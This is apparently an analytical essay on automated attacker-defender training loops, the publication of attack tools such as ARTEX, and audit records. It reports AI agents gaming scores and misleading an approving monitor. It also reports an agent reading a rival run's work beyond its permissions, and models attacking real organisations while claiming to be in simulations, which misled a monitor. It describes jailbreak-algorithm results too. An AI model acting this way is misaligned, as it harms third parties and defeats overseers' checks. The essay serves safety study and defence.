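| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the far edge of the area | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the shelter on top of a box | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | 458 million |

Baker and colleagues give the figures for the first five strategies, and *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) gives the figure for the last. All the figures are approximate. Elsewhere in their paper, Baker and colleagues put the fourth strategy at 132 million games.

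Surfing relied on a flaw in the simulator, which let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a nearby box, grab it and ride it across the area. Packt Hub lists other exploits that the OpenAI team found. Some hiders used errors in the contact physics to push ramps out of the playing area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI acknowledges that the designers did not know their environment allowed some of the strategies.

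Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end with the locked ramps, but surfing appeared about 270 million games later. An overseer who watched the first half of that period would have had good reason to think the agents had stopped finding new strategies.

Watching the rewards would not have corrected this impression. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked how much the agents moved and locked each kind of object, but surfing appeared in those measurements only as a slight increase in box movement. A small trial run would not have helped either, because runs that learned from 16,000 or fewer chunks of play at a time never reached the fourth strategy, while runs that used 64,000 reached it in 34 hours.

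The experiment is good evidence that competition can uncover possibilities nobody planned for, but poor evidence that such discoveries become reusable tools. Surfing works only in a simulator with that particular flaw, and the agents had trouble reusing even their ordinary skills. On five related tests, such as counting hidden objects or building a shelter around a post, they did better than untrained agents on only three, and only slightly. Attacks on language models carry over to new targets far more easily, as the results for GPT-Red showed. Baker and colleagues also thought their environment was too limited to produce a seventh strategy, but nobody expects language to be limited in that way.

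### An agent that writes attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) comes closer to the tools that worry security researchers. In its experiment, an AI coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, tried to improve on published attack algorithms such as GCG, which use a model's internal numbers to search for a string of text that forces a chosen output. The agent wrote programs that search for attacks, rather than writing the attacks itself.

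The researchers gave the agent 33 published methods, the results of each and a script that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. The agent read the results, proposed a variation, programmed it, ran it and started again. The cycle could run without people, although the researchers could step in.

In the first test, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and use to filter harmful messages. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tried them on 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the second test, the agent practised on three small models by forcing them to output random text. The researchers then used the resulting algorithm for prompt injections against MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The injections only had to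 make the model output the word "Hacked". These were the attack success rates:

| Target | Best published method | Best method by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter, 40 requests | 47.5% | 80% |
| MetaSecAlign with 70 billion weights, 50 instructions | 82%, after automatic tuning | 100% |

The second result is more striking, because the agent had never practised on MetaSecAlign or on prompt injection. The researchers had also strengthened the published methods by running 100 rounds of automatic tuning on each of the 25 best, and Claude still outperformed all of them on the practice task with its sixth experiment.

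The target models in these experiments were fixed and did not learn from the attacks, so *Claudini* shows one side of a loop making tools but cannot show what would happen if the other side responded. A defender trained on the new algorithms' output might learn to resist them, or the agent might find another variation. The experiments do show that a tool developed on one set of models can work on a hardened model outside that set.

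How much the agent discovered is also debatable. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, with a few new ideas for getting a search unstuck. The library of published methods was essential. The practice score measures how far a method is from forcing the chosen text, so lower is better. Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library but only 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access.

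That makes the agent less inventive than the headline result suggests, but it is not very reassuring. Anyone can assemble the same library, and the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

The agents also did things that nobody wanted. Once Claude ran out of real improvements against the safety filter, it began to game the score, for example by making its attack strings longer than the rules allowed. This improved the practice score but not the results on unseen requests. In another run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude run was competing for the same processors, looked up Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. They had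 intended to keep the two runs separate, but both agents had broad permissions on a shared cluster. If a company ran several loops on the same machines, an attack method could spread between projects this way without anyone deciding it should.

The researchers published all the attack algorithms and their evaluation code. They argue that the risk of serious misuse is limited because the algorithms are not much stronger than existing attacks and need access to the target's internal numbers. They add that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy mainly helps attackers who would find them anyway.

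The point about access is persuasive for models that companies keep on their own servers. It is weaker for downloadable models, since anyone who has the file has that access, and both targets in the table were downloadable. The argument about existing weaknesses fits a flaw in one product better than an algorithm. When a researcher reports a flaw, the maker can fix it, and the report is then of little use to criminals. No single maker can fix the weaknesses exposed by an algorithm that finds new attacks on many models.

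### A trained attacker as a by-product

AdvGame trains an attacker and a defender as separate models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* calls the attacker "a notable byproduct" and offers it as a general red-teaming agent that can probe any model. The researchers clearly want the tool, though nobody specified which attacks it would learn.

They tested the attacker by having it write ten attacks for each harmful request on a list. A request counted as a success if at least one attack worked. The table compares the attacker with PAIR, TAP (a similar rewriting method) and GCG. The researchers trained separate attackers for the Qwen and Llama experiments.

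| Target | AdvGame's attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after Self-RedTeam's training | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.4% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after Self-RedTeam's training | 15.9% | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |

The paper describes the attacker's performance as comparable to that of the other methods. This is fair for Qwen but overstates the results for Llama, where the attacker came last against both targets. The claim that it can probe any model goes well beyond this evidence, since every target was a version of one of the two small models the attackers had trained against.

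The main advantage of AdvGame's attacker is convenience. PAIR, TAP and GCG all try something on the target and revise it, whereas AdvGame's attacker writes its ten prompts without this trial and error. The user does not need to know anything about jailbreaks.

The paper recommends keeping trained attackers in controlled settings, but restricting access to the original weights does little to stop somebody from training a new attacker with the public training code. A run is limited to 768 GPU-hours, which would cost up to about $2,300 at a hypothetical $3 per hour, plus the time of a person who knows how to run such code.

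But withholding the code would have prevented other researchers from reproducing the defence. The same training run produces both the attacker and the defender, so code that reproduces the defence also produces the attacker. Anyone who publishes a defence that depends on self-play faces the same problem.

### What happened to ARTEX

Neither of these research projects provides much evidence on whether real attackers pick up such tools. ARTEX is a better test. It is a group of AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a computer network to find its weaknesses. Its developer released it as open-source software in mid-2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the developer, who goes by Autumn-27, meant it for security testing.

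Criminals adopted ARTEX within months. gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, describes an FBI notice about attackers who had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. In October, after investigators linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean banks, Autumn-27 closed the source and said there would be no more public versions.

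By then it was too late to withdraw ARTEX. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still offering it for anyone to download. The security company ThreatBook discontinued a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

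Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a report on ARTEX on 11 November. According to OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of the report, Unit 42 found more than 600 internet hosts running ARTEX and more than 1,300 running CyberStrikeAI, and observed intrusion attempts in several sectors around the world. The agents collected passwords and tried to enter cloud accounts, often without exploiting any software flaw. The summary and Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) both conclude that these tools allow less skilled attackers to carry out complicated intrusions.

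This is strong evidence that a public testing tool can reach real attackers quickly, but much weaker evidence about how much harm the release caused. Some of the 600 hosts running ARTEX may belong to legitimate testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports a separate count of more than 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. The purpose of the rest is unclear, and the gap between the two totals suggests that both are rough.

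Attackers also had alternatives to ARTEX. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes intrusions that used another open-source framework, Cairn, and IT Brew reports on an attacker who ran the Chinese model DeepSeek through a third framework, Hermes Agent. If Autumn-27 had never released ARTEX, some of the same people would probably have used one of these.

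ARTEX also differs from the tools a closed loop might produce, because a person built it for a stated purpose and it breaks into networks rather than getting past a language model's safeguards. It is therefore an example of what can happen after a release, but not evidence of how often a loop will produce something worth stealing. Demand may also differ, since criminals can make money more easily from a break-in at a bank than from a jailbroken chatbot. However, a reliable prompt injection would be worth a lot to criminals now that AI agents read email and place orders.

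### Whether to publish

The argument for publishing attack tools is that developers need strong attacks to test their defences. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences whose developers might have found the weaknesses sooner if they had tested against stronger attacks. OpenAI can afford to build GPT-Red, but a university group or a small company depends on what others release. *Claudini* argues that nobody should believe a defence is robust until it has survived attacks by an agent like the one in its experiments.

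Keeping a tool secret may also delay others only briefly. In the *Claudini* experiments, Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 independently found the same main idea, which suggests that other people with a capable agent would find it too. And defenders can study a public tool. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that attackers' AI agents left distinct traces, and OffSeq's summary describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy enough to detect and block. But Amazon executives quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, warn that attackers can move quickly and blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

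The main argument against publication is that it makes attacks cheaper for everyone. Suppose a tool costs $50,000 to develop and $50 to run against each target. An attacker with 20 targets would pay $2,550 per target if it develops the tool itself, but only $50 if somebody publishes it. For an attacker with 10,000 targets, publication would only reduce the cost per target from $55 to $50. Publication therefore helps small criminal groups a great deal but makes little difference to the largest ones.

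The same reasoning applies to defenders, since small companies gain far more from a free testing tool than OpenAI does. But a defender has to find the tool, run it and fix the flaws it reveals, while an attacker can stop after the first success. ARTEX's first few months suggest that attackers use such tools before defenders have finished these steps.

Agents also build new tools from published ones. The difference between 0.12 and 2.12 in Opus 4.6's practice score came from a library of published methods. Researchers had released these methods one at a time, each with a reasonable case that it added little risk. Each decision may have been right on its own, but none of the researchers could have accounted for what an agent would later make from the whole collection.

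Whether to publish an offensive tool probably depends on what kind it is. A developer who finds an attack template that works on one company's product can tell that company first and publish after the fix, as security researchers have long done with software flaws. Publishing an algorithm that needs the target's weights seems reasonable, because the developers of downloadable models need it most and using it takes some expertise. The case for publishing is weakest for a strong trained attacker, because anybody can use it and the developer can't take it back after release.

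A developer could offer a trained attacker as a testing service, modelled on OpenAI's work with the vending-machine agent. This would give small defenders most of the benefit without giving small attackers the tool. The developer would need to check that customers own the systems they submit, since a criminal could submit a copy of somebody else's system and receive a list of attacks that work on it.

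## Losing the audit trail

A developer that finds one of its attack methods in use elsewhere needs to know which training run produced it, who could have copied it and which models have since trained against it. When a released assistant misbehaves, the developer has to answer similar questions about the defence. The answers depend on the audit trail, but in a closed loop the record may never have been made, or may be too long or too hard to interpret to be useful. An unusable record is easier to fix than a missing one, because a developer can return to it with a better search but cannot log a round that has already finished.

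### What a sufficient record holds

To reconstruct a loop, an outsider needs these records for every round:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the attacker, defender and judge | Which model wrote each attack, which answered it and which scored it |
| All attacks, responses and verdicts, including those that nobody used for training | What each side tried and what the judge missed |
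| The examples that entered each update | What each side trained on |
| Rewards, thresholds and other settings | Whether somebody changed the rules partway through |
| Approvals, with names, dates and the evidence each person saw | Who accepted which risk |

The outsider also has to be able to connect these records, so each attack needs an identifier that links it to the attacker that wrote it, the verdict, the training update and the release. Without identifiers, a developer could have complete lists of attacks and releases and still not know which attacks shaped which release.

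Developers running a small loop can rarely blame storage for a failure to keep records. Diao and colleagues' three rounds produced about 375,000 exchanges, or 3 gigabytes of text at 8,000 characters each. Saving both models after every round would add about 96 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. Simultaneous training is harder to record because both models keep changing. If two models of that size each update 500 times, saving every version takes 16 terabytes, so most developers will save only some of them.

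Security is a more serious difficulty, because a complete record contains working attacks and the saved attackers are offensive tools. This is a reason to restrict access to the record, but not to delete it. A developer can lock away the attacks and weights and let more people read the version numbers, verdict counts and approvals. It can also give a regulator a hash of each saved model, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The regulator can then check years later that nobody has swapped the file, without holding a copy of the attacker.

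### Records that nobody made

A team can lose a judge by replacing it with a better version under the same name. The old verdicts survive, but nobody can re-run the judge that gave them. The record of rule changes can be lost too. Ge and colleagues described their mid-run changes in a paper, but a company that isn't publishing one might mention such a change only in a chat message.

Many of the lessons from a training loop also exist only in the models' weights. Each update combines the effects of thousands of examples in the same set of numbers, so a list of the examples shows what a model trained on but not what it learned from any one of them.

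Attacks are harder to trace when several attackers supply training data for several releases, as GPT-Red and its precursors did at OpenAI. With four attackers and three releases, there are 12 possible routes from an attacker to a product, and more if the developer reuses old attacks to prevent forgetting.

Lessons can also pass between runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face breach, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. If an attacker in a training loop picked up a method from a board like that, its log would show where it read the method, but the explanation of how the method arose would be in another agent's log. A developer who files records by run would have to link the two logs.

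### Tracing a defect through three rounds

A hypothetical defect in the email assistant shows what a single missing link can do. The developer has released the version that came out of round 3. A customer then complains that the assistant sometimes copies clients' names into calendar entries that outsiders can see. Investigators work backwards:

| Round | Record they use | What they find |
|---|---|---|
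| 3 | Saved versions of the defender | The customer's email causes a leak in 58% of tries after round 3, 41% after round 2 and 3% after round 1 |
| 2 | Training examples, with verdicts | 90 of 2,000 examples contain the same leak, and the judge gave all 90 full marks for safety |
| 1 | Version of the judge | The log names the judge only as "latest", and that label now points to a newer model |

After the first two steps, the investigators know that the assistant learned the habit mainly in round 2, and that it did so because the judge rewarded the habit. They needed the saved defenders to find this out. The log lists all 90 leaks as safe responses, so a search for recorded failures would have found nothing.

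They now have two possible explanations for the judge's mistake. Perhaps the judge had never read calendar entries, and the attacker happened to find the gap in round 2. In that case, every product trained with that judge may leak. Or perhaps somebody changed the judge after round 1, for instance to save computing time, and created the gap. Then only the runs after the change are in doubt.

The investigators can't continue without the original judge. If they had it, they could settle this in an afternoon by running it on the 90 exchanges. The developer can still repair this assistant by going back to the round 1 version and removing the bad examples, but it can't tell which other products to check or whether anyone approved a change to the judge.

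Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff traced a real training defect in a similar way. In February 2026, they noticed Claude Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They linked the habit to other training tasks whose prompts did include one. Because they had saved a version of the model from before the habit appeared, they could discard three days of training, change the tasks and continue.

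Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide its thoughts. Engineers traced this to several misconfigurations. By then the company was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

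Some of the flawed tasks stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed valid warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Each of these dismissals was a decision to keep training on a flawed task, so a record of approvals should include dismissed warnings.

### Records that nobody can read

At one exchange a minute, a person would need about three years of full-time work to read Diao and colleagues' 375,000 exchanges. Most developers would ask a model to summarise them. In the email example, round 2 might produce 125,000 exchanges, of which the 90 calendar leaks make up 0.07%. A one-page summary would probably describe the invoices and friendly notes that made up most of the attacks and omit the calendar entries, particularly as the judge had marked them safe. The manager who approves round 3 based on that page would be recorded as the person responsible without ever having seen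 the defect.

The best evidence on how well anyone can read records at this scale comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its old transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. The transcripts came from evaluations of cybersecurity capabilities, not from an attacker and defender training against each other, but a closed loop with capable agents would leave the same kind of record.

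Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The search began on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day, but the earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

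One reason is that Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Sampling works well for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs.

The July search was also incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while assembling material for METR, the independent evaluation organisation, staff found these transcripts, which included a fourth incident, dating from January.

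Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed these, which would have taken one person about 380 working years at five minutes each. Five minutes is a short time for this material, since each of the incident runs had lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

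The second search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search. If each incident has the same independent chance of detection, a search that misses 20% of incidents will still find all four 41% of the time, and one that misses half will do so 6% of the time. The search also covered only one kind of problem. Looking for signs of internet access would not reveal a calendar leak, so investigators need to know roughly what to search for.

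### When the reader believes the model

Finding the right transcript doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Because of this, the monitor classified the activity as harmless and flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning but kept the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

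Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem, because the monitor sometimes needs it to detect harm. In another incident, the monitor would probably have caught the run only because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and written about it. A developer can have a monitor read each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate when the results differ. A summary written by a model needs similar care, because it may repeat the first model's account of what it did.

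People made a similar mistake in July, when Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks some of the models showed "biased reasoning", meaning they read the evidence selectively to justify continuing with the task. Anthropic acknowledges that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

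The researchers reached their new view partly by re-running the models from saved points with altered evidence. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the re-runs, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67%, but adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%. This suggests that the model knew the company was real and assumed it had permission. The experiment requires the full transcript and a copy of the model, so nobody could run it from a summary.

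Even with these records, Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning when it examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series. Milder versions of the reasoning occurred during training but did not become more common as it went on, which is evidence against the training having consistently rewarded them.

A version of Mythos 5 saved midway through its reinforcement learning was more useful. Researchers trained a second branch from it with more tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, then scored that branch and the released model for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The new branch averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic still doesn't know what caused the fault, but it has found that adding these tasks reduces it.

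The account also lets an outsider judge whether one decision was reasonable, because Anthropic reports what it knew at the time. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which used an early set of these boundary tasks. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was little evidence then that the tasks helped. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

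### What Amazon's logs prove

Amazon's system for testing its network defences, Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA), is easier to audit. It sets AI agents that imitate intruders against agents that write detection rules. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon details internal ATA cybersecurity automation system* (2025) reports that the agents run real commands that a hacker would use, but in a simulated copy of Amazon's internal systems. According to Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats*, this copy is completely isolated from live systems and customer data, and a person has to approve each new rule before Amazon puts it into production.

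ATA accepts an attacking agent's report that a technique worked only if time-stamped logs from a particular machine confirm it, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Autonomous Threat Analysis for Cybersecurity at Scale* (2025). The defending agents test their rules by querying databases of these logs, and the system records every action the agents take. A persuasive but false account like the one that misled Anthropic's monitor would have much less effect in ATA.

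The logs can prove that a command ran on a certain machine at a certain time and whether a rule detected it, which largely avoids the judge errors described in earlier sections. But the copy may behave differently from Amazon's live systems, or the agents may have missed something an intruder would try, and the logs can't rule out either.

In one test, an improved rule caught all 64 variants of a common attack technique and raised no false alarms on an hour of audit data from Amazon's live systems. ATA generated the variants itself, so the rule may have overfitted to its training opponent. Even if the variants had been a random sample of real attacks, a rule that misses 4% of attacks would have caught all 64 about 7% of the time. The hour of live data is also a short test, which a rule that raises one false alarm a day would pass 96% of the time.

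ATA's other advantage is that it stores its lessons in detection rules, which an engineer can read and compare with earlier versions. When a rule fails, the engineer can look for the faulty condition, but a language model that has trained in a loop has no such condition to find. Amazon's logs are a good example of how to record attacks and verdicts, but they don't solve the problem of lessons stored in a model's weights.

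### What the EU requires

Some developers have a duty under the EU's AI Act to document their attacks on their own models. Recital 114, as The Decoder quotes it, refers to "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of models", by internal or independent testers. The duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the European Commission describes their providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic but not most university groups that publish self-play methods.

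These companies can demonstrate compliance through the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission has confirmed as adequate for this purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Code calls for evaluations that others can reproduce, which a developer can't provide after overwriting the judge. Companies must also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

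It is less clear whether these rules apply to the rounds inside a training run. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Companies have to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. A developer could set one after every tenth round, or whenever the attacker breaks a certain share of outside systems. The Code also gives a reason to keep track of information about serious incidents in advance. By the time a company learns of an incident, the information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented", as happened to the judge in the email example.

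But companies choose and justify their own trigger points, and the lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's full standards. Companies must complete the full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this assessment as a process for major deployment decisions. A developer could document a thorough adaptive test of the final defender, keep that report for ten years and discard the records of the training rounds that produced that defender.

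The attacker is even easier to leave out of the records. OpenAI never releases GPT-Red, so no release triggers a full assessment of it, and it may appear only in the account of how OpenAI tested and trained GPT-5.6. A regulator could argue that an attacker strong enough to break most outside systems should have its own file, because the Code ties the level of detail to the level of risk. This seems a fair reading of the Code's purpose, but none of these provisions clearly requires a record of each round.

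### Whether loops record more than people do

Supporters of automation can point out that human red teams also keep poor records. A tester who tries 50 ideas may write down only the three that worked, while an automated loop can log all 50. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because software had recorded them. The company could also re-run a model from the moment before a bad decision, which nobody can do with a person.

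This is a strong argument if the developer logs what the agents did. According to Arent's notes on a 2026 talk by Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen, of the security company Dreadnode, automated attackers don't take the same path twice, so a checklist written in advance stops describing what happened. A ticked-off test plan may be a tolerable record of a human exercise, but it is nearly worthless as a record of an automated loop.

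Human testers leave shorter records than automated ones do. One person reading an attack a minute would need about four months to read the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues published, compared with three years for the records of Diao and colleagues' small experiment. An investigator can also ask a human tester why an attack seemed worth trying. A model can be asked too, but its answer may be less reliable. When Anthropic's researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see the reply. Human testers also misremember and protect themselves, so their answers aren't fully reliable either.

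A well-run loop probably keeps a better record of attacks than a human team does, but not a better record of decisions. Software can log every exchange automatically, but it won't capture why a manager accepted a new judge or dismissed a warning unless somebody writes that down. When people attack and repair a model by hand, several of them usually remember such choices. A loop may involve only a few human decisions per round, so recording them takes little time, but if the developer doesn't, there may be nobody to ask.

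## Where people can check the loop, and what each check costs

A developer could also automate those few decisions, partly for speed. Anvil needed a day or two to find severe jailbreaks that people often failed to find in weeks, so a loop that waits for a person after every round loses much of its advantage. The person may also have little to add. If an agent chooses better training methods than an experienced researcher would, requiring the researcher's approval wastes time and may lead to worse choices.

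### Automated researchers without human guidance

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the second argument in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked AI agents to repair ten faults in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Two of the faults were giving in to jailbreaks and giving in to prompt injections. The others were sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

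Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated this cycle:

1. It read a survey of published research and a leaderboard of what the team had tried so far.
2. It chose a training method and described it in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
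4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the other agents could see the score.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

It then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on three benchmarks, and training raises two of them to 0.8 but not the third. The gaps closed are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the geometric mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.33.

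Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all the audits by Petri, a tool that uses another model to generate new scenarios that might provoke the fault.

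Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rates, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the GPUs.

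The researchers' ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving each of the five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety had disappeared after about 20 methods.

The comparison with people overstates the agents' advantage. The researchers submitted their ideas without being able to test and revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic's chart for deception also compares the agents' result, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average human idea, which closed 20%. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one.

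The agents also relied on human ideas in every run, because they all read the published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. Without internet access, a team with the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap and a team without it closed 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. The experiment therefore shows that one more suggestion from a researcher adds little once an agent has read the literature.

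It also covers only the defence half of a loop, and only faults that a benchmark can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating research tasks that are hard to supervise could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no agent intends sabotage. Deciding whether a red team has tried enough kinds of attack is one such task, because no benchmark lists the attacks that everyone has missed.

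### How the agents gamed their scores

After each run, a monitor read what the agents had done, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, an agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved methods. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

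In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weak one supervising. Anthropic reports that two researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in seven days, and that the agents then closed 97% for about $18,000. Chen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. Anthropic has also found that Claude can extract test answers from a remote service and report only its best results.

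The 2.4% rate is low, but it includes only what the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Anthropic expects that future models may not reveal their cheating so openly in their reasoning.

The agents could work unsupervised for two days because people had already chosen the benchmarks, banned the obvious shortcuts and kept a test hidden from them. An overseer of a red-team loop can use five checks in the same way, most of which don't require a person to choose the next attack.

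### Approving the judge and the goals

In the first check, a person approves what the loop will reward. This catches a loop that is improving at the wrong thing, a problem that further training will not correct.

Chen and colleagues show how much this choice matters. When they scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams that each trained against a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress, on average, on the others.

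The other problem was refusals of harmless requests. In a larger run, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harm in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring version closed more of the gap than the eventual winner, by 48.0 to 21.6 on the study's scale, but it refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on such refusals in advance, and this ruled it out. Without that limit, it would have ranked first on the leaderboard despite being less useful.

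Approving a benchmark takes little time. Before admitting one, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses, which would take under two hours at two minutes each. But a sample this small can miss a judge's errors. If a judge gets 5% of responses wrong, there is a 28% chance that a sample of 25 will include none of its mistakes.

An approved limit can also be too loose to have any effect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with 200 test prompts, only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points counted as clear. The models' ability to follow instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but none of these falls led to a rejection.

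Approval also goes out of date as the attacks and responses change, so the overseer needs to look at a fresh sample every few rounds and whenever somebody changes the judge.

Mistakes at this stage can do damage outside the loop. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. The experiment used far more faulty tasks than a normal run would contain, but a red-team loop with a bad judge also rewards cheating round after round.

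### Reviewing the data before training

A person can also read the attacks, responses and verdicts before either model learns from them. This catches the judge's individual mistakes while they are still easy to remove. In the email example, 90 of the 2,000 exchanges in round 2 contained a calendar leak that the judge had marked as safe.

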